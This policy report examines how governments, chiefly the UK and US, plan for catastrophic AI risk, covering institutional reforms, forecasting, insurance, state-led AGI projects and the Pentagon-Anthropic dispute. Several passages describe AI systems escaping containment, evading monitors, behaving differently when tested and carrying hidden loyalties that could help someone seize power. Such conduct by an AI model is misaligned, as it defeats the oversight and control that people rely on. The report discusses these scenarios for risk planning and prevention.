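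Public bodies also find it hard to match what AI companies pay. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, a high salary for a British civil servant. Leading American AI companies were offering experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars, plus shares that could be worth much more. The institute has still grown quickly, so some people will accept less money for work they consider important. An ordinary ministry or regulator without the institute's reputation and computers would probably find it harder to recruit them.

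Secrecy makes mistakes last longer because outside scientists cannot challenge figures that officials withhold. Hilton could criticise Britain's planning for new infectious diseases because the public register had stated the expected number of deaths. The government has published much more of its assessment since 2023. It still withholds some risks for good reason, since a detailed account of Britain's weaknesses would help an attacker. With AI, companies' trade secrets also keep information from outsiders.

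Officials are less reluctant to state probabilities than critics sometimes suggest. The register gives a likelihood for each published acute risk, and the Cabinet Office's method includes a rating of how confident officials are in the scores. They are more reluctant with unfamiliar risks. Some civil servants told Hilton that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could describe a concrete, imminent danger.

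To address this, Hilton wanted officials to publish numerical estimates and state how good the evidence behind them is. Mengesha and colleagues would rather plan for many scenarios without first deciding which are likely, because experts disagree so widely about AI. Their approach could help a government choose which emergency powers to prepare. It is less helpful to an official who asks a finance ministry for money and has to explain why AI deserves it more than floods do. A wide numerical range would help that official more than no estimate, as long as it is labelled honestly.

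### Slow laws and fast models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. If models' performance kept doubling every eight months, the pace Britain's testing institute found in some areas, it would double eight times in a period that long.

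The delay encourages lawmakers to wait. A rule written early may regulate the wrong thing, but by the time the evidence is clear, companies and parties have usually taken sides. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that an official can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised". The best time to influence a policy may therefore be when officials know least about the technology.

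Governments can move much faster when they don't need a new law, as the US Commerce Department showed with its letter to Anthropic. Some legislatures also move quickly. California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill. A government that already has emergency powers therefore has less excuse to blame slow legislation, though fast decisions can also be badly reasoned.

### Do companies and donors think further ahead?

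Elections, public pay scales and the slow passage of laws are particular to government, but companies can also lack time and get used to reacting to events. A person in a policy role at a major AI company told Nathan and Hyams that the company would probably "remain in reactive mode" about public perceptions of political influence on it. Another interviewee, who had worked on science policy in government and at a large corporation, was surprised by how similar the two were. Both were bureaucratic, divided into separate units and cautious.

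Companies may also discount the future more heavily than governments do. An investor who wants a 10% yearly return would value a $1 billion loss in 30 years at $57 million today, less than half the figure at the higher US government discount rate. A founder who controls a company can take a longer view, but competitors and shareholders make that difficult. AI companies can act faster than governments, though, since they can change a safety rule in a day without consulting a legislature.

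Donors have the most freedom. They don't face voters or competitors, which is partly why they paid for research on AI disasters when almost no ministry would. They can also lose interest without having to explain themselves to the public, as nuclear researchers found when the MacArthur Foundation left their field.

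## Which reforms have been tried, and have they worked?

Reformers have tried to get round these obstacles by creating new bodies and changing how officials estimate and plan for risk. Governments have usually accepted the changes that cost little and left ministries in charge. They have been much more reluctant to let an outsider judge their preparations. Israel and Hungary gave watchdogs unusually strong powers, but took those powers away within about five years.

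### Ord's three lines of defence

The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up the most detailed British plan in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (2021). He wanted the government to apply the three lines of defence to the country's worst risks.

| Line | Who | What they would do about AI | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
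| Managing | Eight risk units inside ministries, one of them for AI | Track AI progress, bring technical experts into government, find computers for safety researchers | 24, including 3 for AI | £2.08 million, including £260,000 for AI |
| Overseeing | A Chief Risk Officer with an Office for Risk Management | Make a minister responsible for AI risk and check that the ministry's plans are good enough | 11 | £999,000 |
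| Auditing | A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government | Examine how well the system works and recommend changes | 13 | £1.02 million |

Suppose officials feared that a model might escape from its developer's computers. Under Ord's proposal, the AI unit in the business ministry would write an emergency plan. The Chief Risk Officer would check the plan and press the minister to fix any weaknesses. The institute would examine the whole arrangement, including the Chief Risk Officer's role. Ord wanted people outside the ministry to check its work because a ministry that promotes AI has a reason to play down the technology's dangers.

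Ord also budgeted £4.14 million a year for initial projects, more than half of it for AI. Most of the AI money would pay for 16 technical specialists across government. He did not estimate the cost of computers for safety researchers, which could easily have been the largest expense.

The plan did not fully separate audit from oversight. The head of the institute would chair a committee that the Chief Risk Officer reported to, so the auditor would help supervise the office it audited. The institute could also raise its own money. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's version for a House of Lords committee, said that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million to the reforms. That money might have helped start the reforms, but it would have left part of a public system dependent on private donors.

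### The parliamentary group for future generations

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers with no legal powers, had been pressing for reforms of this kind since 2017. It grew out of work by Cambridge students, and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supported its staff. Sam Hilton, the critic of Britain's minimum-probability rule, helped run it.

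The group claims some credit for the Lords committee that took up Ord's ideas. The claim is plausible because the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, sat on the committee, and a minister later called him the father of its report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). But peers set up the committee in October 2020, when Covid had already made the subject hard to ignore, so the group may have had more influence on what the committee studied than on whether it was created.

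Researchers also reached ministers directly. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* reports that Penny Mordaunt, then responsible for resilience, said the government needed to understand the Oxford institute's work on threats to humanity. The group had less success with legislation. John Bird, a peer, introduced several versions of a bill to protect future generations, modelled on a Welsh law, but none passed.

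### What the Lords asked for

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) drew on evidence from 85 witnesses. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, separate from the ministries and led by a Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit departments against them and publish its own analysis, combining jobs that Ord had divided between the Chief Risk Officer and the institute. One body would be simpler to create, but nobody outside it would be responsible for checking whether its standards were good.

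Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience. Oliver Letwin, who had held a similar job in the Cabinet Office, told the committee that this would fail because the minister would always be too junior to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend more "on something that is not happening". He wanted an independent body, created by law, that would report every year on whether the government had followed its advice.

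Senior UK civil servants disliked the idea of a government chief risk officer. In Dunton's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* (2022), Alex Chisholm, the Cabinet Office's top official, warned that departments might treat risk as "somebody else's problem". He also doubted that one person could be an authority on about 130 kinds of risk. Chris Wormald, who ran the health ministry during the pandemic, questioned whether anybody could do the job for a government that covers 40% of the economy.

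The first objection partly misunderstands the role. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) compared the Lords' version with one from MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, and found that the officer would not manage any risks in either. The head of each department would remain responsible. Officials might still relax if they knew somebody else was checking, but the same is true of financial auditing, which few people would abolish. The officer also wouldn't need to be an expert on every risk, just as the government's chief scientific adviser doesn't need to be an expert on every science.

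### A version without a Chief Risk Officer

The Institute for Government, a think tank, proposed a compromise in July 2022 that seemed to accept Chisholm's view. Dunton described it in *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid* (2022):

- The top civil servant in each department would be explicitly responsible for its emergency plans.
- A stronger Cabinet Office unit would hold departments to account. It would be separate from the team that handles crises, so that today's emergency did not crowd out work on later ones.
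- Parliament and the National Audit Office would examine the results.

A senior minister would settle disputes between departments. The think tank also suggested that the government consider an external adviser like the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that reports on Britain's progress in cutting emissions.

This plan needed fewer new bodies than Ord's and relied more on the Cabinet Office. Until then, the Office's emergency planners had acted as referees without the power to audit anyone.

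### What the government adopted

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) looked encouraging. The government accepted nine of the Lords' 30 recommendations, agreed with 18 "in principle" and rejected all or part of two. It postponed a decision on the remaining one, which was to rename the emergency planning team.

The government's agreement in principle often led to little action. It agreed in principle with the proposal for an independent office, for example, but promised only to think about it. Lord Berkeley summarised the whole response as "we’ll talk about it a bit more and not do a great deal", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). In January 2023 the minister Lucy Neville-Rolfe confirmed that the government would not create the office.

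The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body in July 2024, and its chair, Heather Hallett, called this the most important of the inquiry's ten recommendations. The new Labour government avoided a decision, as Markson reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (2025). It accepted the need for independent advice but wanted more time to decide how to get it. It promised eight standing groups of outside experts and more "red teams", which look for flaws in official plans.

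| Proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A ministerial committee on resilience | Adopted it |
| Separate teams for long-term planning and for crises | Adopted them |
| A longer view in the risk assessment | Extended it to five years for some risks, though the Lords wanted 15 for the most serious |
| Yearly scrutiny by Parliament | Introduced a yearly statement, without the independent audits the Lords wanted |
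| Outside challenge | Promised expert groups and red teams |
| A Chief Risk Officer | Appointed a head of resilience and a head of the risk management profession instead |
| An independent body | Rejected it in 2023 and left it undecided in January 2025 |

The substitutes are weaker than the originals. Toby Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, told MPs and peers at the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* session (2023) that the new head of resilience was impressive but reported to two bosses and might struggle to make more senior officials listen. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said in the same session that the reforms were a step in the right direction but still failed to settle who owned each risk and who checked the owner.

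Labour then changed the ownership rules slightly. It kept lead departments responsible for smaller emergencies and promised the Cabinet Office a larger role in preparing for catastrophic ones (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This might help with AI if officials classed it as a catastrophic risk, but they class it as a chronic one.

In November 2026, a second Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, concluded in *Are we ready?* that the government "appears complacent" and that Britain was underprepared. It asked for a Cabinet minister for resilience with no other job and a Chief Resilience Officer as senior as the head of a ministry, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The government had by then appointed five Chief Resilience Officers, but only for local areas, the Cabinet Office reported. Five years after Ord proposed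 a similar national post, a parliamentary committee was still asking for one.

The government gave the AI Security Institute a budget of £66 million in 2025/26, about 250 times the cost of the AI unit Ord proposed. The institute tracks AI progress, employs technical experts and funds safety research, as he wanted. But it has no duty to prepare the country for an AI disaster. Nobody else has that duty either, and there is no Chief Risk Officer to ask why. The oversight office and the independent institute would together have cost about £2 million a year, or 3% of the AI Security Institute's budget, so money was probably not the main obstacle. The US Congress made a similar choice in 2022, when it kept a global catastrophic risk assessment but dropped the committee that would have acted on it.

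### Bodies that speak for future people

Other countries have set up bodies to represent future generations directly. Most of these bodies deal mainly with the environment, public services or economic change, so their record is only indirect evidence of whether such bodies can reduce catastrophic risk.

| Place | Arrangement | Main power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Parliament's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Responds to a government report on the future in each parliamentary term | Became permanent in 2000 |
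| Israel | Commissioner for Future Generations, from 2001 | Could demand information and time to comment on bills | Parliament appointed no successor after 2006 and later abolished the post |
| Hungary | Parliamentary commissioner, from 2008 | Could investigate complaints and challenge harmful projects | Became a deputy with fewer powers in 2012 |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Can review public bodies and make recommendations | Still operates |
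| New Zealand | Long-term insights briefings, under a 2020 law | Department heads must publish one at least every three years | Completed one round and began another |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could in effect delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Members of parliament complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. The commission had no strong group of voters to defend it, so members could let it lapse at little political risk.

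Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, had a substantial legal staff and used his powers mostly on environmental cases. The Fidesz government's new constitution then merged the country's specialist ombudsmen into one office. The government described this as a simplification, while critics saw it as part of a wider weakening of checks on the government's power. The merger may therefore have had less to do with Fülöp's work than with the government's two-thirds majority, which allowed it to rewrite the constitution.

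Finland's committee has lasted much longer. Its 17 members are MPs and they control it, so other politicians have less reason to see it as a rival. Its influence is hard to trace because it rarely handles legislation. It has probably helped MPs discuss distant problems with less party conflict, but it cannot make ministries prepare for them.

The Welsh commissioner has more formal influence, because public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so. The best-known test was a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the commissioner opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister cited the cost as well as the environment, so it is unclear whether the commissioner changed the result.

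New Zealand tries to protect its briefings from political pressure by having department heads write them independently of ministers. Department heads must also consult the public on the subject and the draft. The Treasury used its 2025 briefing to discuss how public finances should cope with economic shocks. But each department largely chooses its own subject, so a catastrophic risk that no department is responsible for may not be discussed in any briefing.

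### More ambitious institutions

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argue that such bodies do too little to change what politicians gain and lose by their decisions. They propose four reforms:

1. Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and keep records of what worked.
2. Officials would publish a "posterity impact assessment" of how a proposed law might affect future people.
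3. Randomly chosen citizens would meet in assemblies to consider the interests of future generations.
4. A second chamber of the legislature would represent future people and take part in making law.

The chamber would have the most power and would be the hardest to create, since existing legislators would have to give up some of their power. Future people also cannot vote out a member who misjudges their interests, so members could present their own preferences as those of future generations. Random selection makes it harder for a party or an industry to capture the chamber, but members would still not know what people in 2200 will want. Preventing extinction is an easier case, because almost any future person would want that.

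Impact assessments are easier to introduce but also easier to evade. Since 1970, American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects. By the 2010s a full study took about four and a half years on average, and the final document ran to more than 600 pages. The law requires an agency to consider the damage but lets it go ahead anyway. A ministry required to assess effects on future generations could likewise hire a consultant to write the report and then proceed as planned.

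Vague duties are also hard to enforce in court. In 2019, parents in Wales tried to use the future generations law to challenge a school closure. The judge refused, calling the law's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". A duty to "consider catastrophic AI risk" could fail the same way. A duty to rehearse the shutdown of a rented data centre every year would be narrower, but anyone could tell whether officials had met it.

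### Do better forecasts help?

Forecasting has stronger evidence behind it than any of the new institutions. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events that will soon happen or not, and the organisers score them. The usual measure is the Brier score:

**score = (probability given − outcome)²**

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

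From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament with several university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them about events such as elections and conflicts. It found that:

- about an hour of training in probability made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate
- people forecast better in teams than alone
- the top 2% or so, whom the project called "superforecasters", stayed unusually accurate from year to year.

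Governments have set up their own forecasting platforms. American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for about ten years but closed it around 2020. Britain launched an internal platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020, and within a year 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and some allied governments had used it. These platforms can identify good forecasters, but there is much less public evidence that they have changed an important decision, and busy ministers can ignore forecasts as easily as they can ignore reports.

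The method is also weakest for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.1%. If nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which barely distinguishes them even though one estimate is ten times the other. Organisers would need hundreds of similar questions to tell which forecaster was better, and they can't run hundreds of independent trials of human extinction.

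The Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce this problem in 2022 by having superforecasters and specialists debate existential risks for months. Specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

On shorter-term questions from the same tournament that have since been resolved, both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists came closer. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists could still be wrong about extinction, which depends on much more than mathematical ability, but the results suggest that officials should not treat a good record in predicting elections as proof of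 good judgement about AI.

### Asking citizens to imagine the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo uses an approach called Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion take the role of people living decades from now and argue for their interests.

Saijo and colleagues used a laboratory game to test whether having someone speak for future generations changes a group's decisions. Each group of three chose between taking 3,600 yen and taking 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller, sustainable payment, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had to speak for later groups.

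This is a large effect for such an easy change. But the players knew exactly how much the next group would lose from their choice, and each had to give up only a few dollars, whereas in AI policy neither the sacrifice nor the benefit is known.

The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the method for real decisions. From 2015, residents discussed the town's future, some as themselves and some as residents of 2060. Those speaking as future residents gave more weight to long-term problems, and the exercises helped win support for higher water charges to maintain the pipes. The result is promising, though the problem was a familiar one. The method could help a government decide how much AI risk the public should accept, but it is less useful for estimating how large that risk is.

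### Planning by capability

Forecasting becomes less important if a government prepares for many possible events at once. Armed forces have used this approach, called capability-based planning, since at least the early 2000s, when the Pentagon became less sure whom it would have to fight. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI. The method has four steps:

1. Planners write a wide range of scenarios without first deciding which are likely.
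2. For each scenario, they list what the government would have to be able to do, such as trace an AI agent or disconnect a data centre.
3. They compare that list with what the government can already do.
4. They give priority to missing abilities that many scenarios need, or that would make the whole response fail.

This avoids the minimum-probability rule that can leave a new AI risk out of Britain's assessment. It also gives auditors something definite to check.

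Britain already plans partly in this way. The Cabinet Office uses the effects of every listed emergency, such as deaths or power cuts, to decide what general abilities the country needs. But the list doesn't include an AI emergency, and Britain found when Covid arrived that this kind of planning is only as broad as the scenarios behind it.

The American experience is also discouraging. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Department of Homeland Security drew up a list of capabilities the country should have, and Congress gave states and cities tens of billions of dollars in preparedness grants. Congress's auditors complained for years that the department could not measure how much the grants had improved those capabilities. Such a list works much better when someone sets a clear standard for each capability and tests it.

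### Borrowing from engineers

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps. They start with an initial fault, ask how often each safeguard would fail to stop it, and multiply. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for an AI system that sometimes tries to leave its test environment:

| Step | If the safeguards fail independently | If one weakness can defeat two of them |
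|---|---|---|
| Escape attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that monitoring misses an attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that containment then fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that staff then fail to shut it down | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Escapes expected per year | 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years | 0.005, or one in 200 years |

Changing one number makes the second result 50 times higher. A model capable of evading its monitor might also be able to escape its containment, so the figure that assumes these safeguards fail independently could be badly misleading. The exercise is useful largely because it makes developers state such assumptions where others can challenge them.

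The nuclear record supports using the method with care. A large American study in 1975 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Critics rightly said that the study understated its uncertainty. Regulators made little use of the method until 1979, but adopted it much more widely after a stuck valve and confused operators caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year.

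Failure rates are harder to estimate for AI than for equipment such as pumps. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail over many years, but a new AI model might replace its predecessor within months and perform better in some ways and worse in others. Unlike a pump, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Developers could still record monitoring failures and near misses, and these records would gradually replace some of the guesses.

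### Pricing disasters like terrorist attacks

Carpenter proposes pricing the risk of AI disasters the way US insurers price the risk of terrorist attacks. After September 2001, insurers had little history on which to base prices, and many stopped covering terrorism. Specialist firms then built models that combined lists of likely targets, types of attack and experts' estimates of how likely each was. The models simulated the damage from thousands of possible attacks to estimate the average yearly loss.

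Private insurers would not carry the whole risk of terrorism. A 2002 US law requires them to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government promises to pay most of the losses above a certain level. The scheme covers at most $100 billion in losses a year.

An insurer could build a similar model for AI and charge developers less for better containment. This would reward safety without officials having to specify each safeguard. It would also force someone to estimate the risk numerically, though the estimate could be very uncertain. A disaster that would cost $10 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year implies a basic premium of $10 million. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

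Terrorism insurance is an encouraging precedent for creating a market where none existed, but it is weaker evidence that insurance prices prevent disasters. American insurers often charge for terrorism cover according to a building's location and size, and the government's guarantee lowers the price, so owners may gain little by improving security. A government guarantee to cover AI losses could similarly reduce developers' incentive to be careful, unless the government charged for it. No insurance scheme can compensate anyone for extinction, so insurance could only cover smaller catastrophes.

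### What the survivors have in common

The reforms that lasted fit into work that politicians and officials already do. Finland's committee answers a report that the government has to write anyway. Britain's longer risk horizon changed a form that departments already filled in. Cosmic Bazaar asks analysts for probabilities about questions they were already studying. None of these reforms can stop a minister from acting, which is probably part of why they survived. Israel's commission, which could slow legislation, lasted one term.

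The record is discouraging for anyone who wants a strong AI watchdog, but it includes only a handful of cases, and some stronger bodies do survive. Britain's Climate Change Committee has operated since 2008. It cannot give the government orders, but the law sets limits on emissions every five years, the committee reports publicly on progress towards them, and ministers have to reply. A government can still miss a target, but it cannot easily hide the failure. In 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the law behind this arrangement.

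An AI equivalent would do best to measure the government capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues describe, since nobody can measure the danger itself. An independent body could test every year whether the government can receive a warning, find a runaway system and cut off its computers, and the law could require ministers to respond publicly to the results. This is close to the auditing body Ord proposed in 2021, which is the part of the plan that British governments have been least willing to accept.

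## Could government ownership increase the danger?

Some people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously do not want governments to be responsible for reducing it. They fear that a state would neglect the danger, speed up the race to build powerful AI, turn the technology on its own citizens, or write rules that protect today's leading companies. Others think that campaigners overstate the danger and that special powers to prevent a catastrophe would do more harm than good.

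### Do governments have the right incentives?

The broadest argument is that politicians and officials have weak incentives to prevent an AI catastrophe. They win support by helping well-organised groups, keeping the country ahead of its rivals and delivering benefits before the next election. Most victims of a catastrophe would live in other countries, and it might happen after current leaders had left office. Critics point to public debt and climate change, where governments have left large burdens to future taxpayers and people abroad.

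The critics expect regulators to handle misuse of AI badly, making some sensible rules but many that are too strict, because the public blames regulators for the harms they allow but rarely for the benefits they prevent. They expect governments to do almost nothing about loss of control, because no organised group is asking them to. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about local news and royalties for musicians.

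The critics' main precedent is nuclear technology. The US government regulated civilian reactors strictly while it built a stockpile that peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. The critics expect governments to do the same with AI, restricting civilian uses while building up military ones, and there are signs of this. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely. The UN's scientific panel on AI is allowed to study only non-military uses.

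The prediction about loss of control has not held up well. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US testing institute in 2024. By late 2026 the EU's AI Office was asking developers whether their models could escape from test environments, and Britain's prime minister was campaigning for human control of AI. So far, though, governments have mostly tested models, asked questions and made declarations. There is little evidence that any of them would accept slower growth or a weaker military position for safety.

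National self-interest also justifies more prevention than the critics allow. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so their government has reason to ignore most of the harm from a global disaster. Yet Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that the United States should spend much more on prevention.

Refusing to regulate would not remove the military danger, because an army can buy AI whether or not a safety agency exists. Armed forces also adapt commercial models, so rules that slowed commercial development would probably slow military AI too.

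### Would a state speed up the race?

Leaders tend to favour caution and agreements with rivals if they see AI as a danger that all countries share, but more spending, faster work and secrecy if they see it as a prize that one country will win. Some people who work on AI risk worry that governments will compete for the prize by default and then find it hard to change course, since governments drop programmes less easily than companies do. They would rather governments began with steps they are unlikely to regret, such as training officials, paying for alignment research, watching foreign AI projects and helping companies protect their models from theft.

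The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how a programme can outlast its original purpose. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

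In 2026, the US government treated AI as both a contest with China and a risk the two countries shared. Officials tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for the technology. AI companies were already racing each other, but the government could make the race faster and harder to stop.

### What would a state-led project need?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts about how to make such a project less dangerous, but took no position on whether the government should pursue one.

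The Defense Production Act lets US presidents direct industry for national defence. A president might be able to use it to claim so many advanced chips that nobody else could train a leading model, without nationalising any company. How far the Act goes is disputed.

A state-led project would have advantages. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model. Merging rival developers could also allow more time for safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of China. The company can pause for two months of safety work before it loses its lead, while a merged American project could pause for nine. But if the merger frightened China into a crash programme that cut the gap to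 one month, the project would have less time than the company had.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards:

1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
2. Work stops at agreed danger levels, and both engineers and leaders can call an emergency halt.
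3. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, can block decisions such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint.
5. A geopolitical team tracks foreign projects and plans for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Researchers develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
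7. The board decides how far AI may take over the research.

Some of these have precedents. OpenAI's safety plan called for new tests whenever effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic's called for them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting a system the US government set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

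With these safeguards, leaders would hear about a danger quickly, but a president who had promised to beat China could still pressure the board or try to replace its members. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if that proves unsafe. Judging by the Manhattan Project, this would be the hardest safeguard to keep.

### How AI could help someone seize power

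Anyone who wants to take power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described how advanced AI could remove this check:

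- A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law.
- Someone involved in training a model could give it a hidden loyalty, which would then reach every ministry or army unit that used it.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons that nobody else could match.

An elected leader might use AI to stay in power without a coup. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff in 1989, one for every 180 people in the country. With AI, a government could read the messages of every journalist, judge and opposition politician using a tiny fraction of that staff, which would help its leader win elections that still looked normal.

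Davidson and his colleagues want AI models that refuse to help with a coup, and auditors who search those models for hidden loyalties. They also want several branches of government to have access to strong AI, so that a president cannot outmatch the legislature and the courts.

The head of an AI company could try the same thing, and a company has no opposition party or supreme court to resist the attempt. The argument is therefore against concentrated control, whether public or private. A state-run monopoly would increase the danger by removing rival developers, while a testing institute would hardly affect it. The danger is limited for now because governments still rely on people to do most of the work in their armies and ministries.

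### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute showed how the US government may react when a company tries to limit the government's use of AI. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms banned using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

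On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

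The Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared, saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its product. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, they also worried that the company might disable the model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports Trump, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. This position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board.

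Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Who counts as a risk under the law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive |
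| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo, and that the government had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. The company could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed, or see how the Pentagon used it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

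The judges in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

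On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

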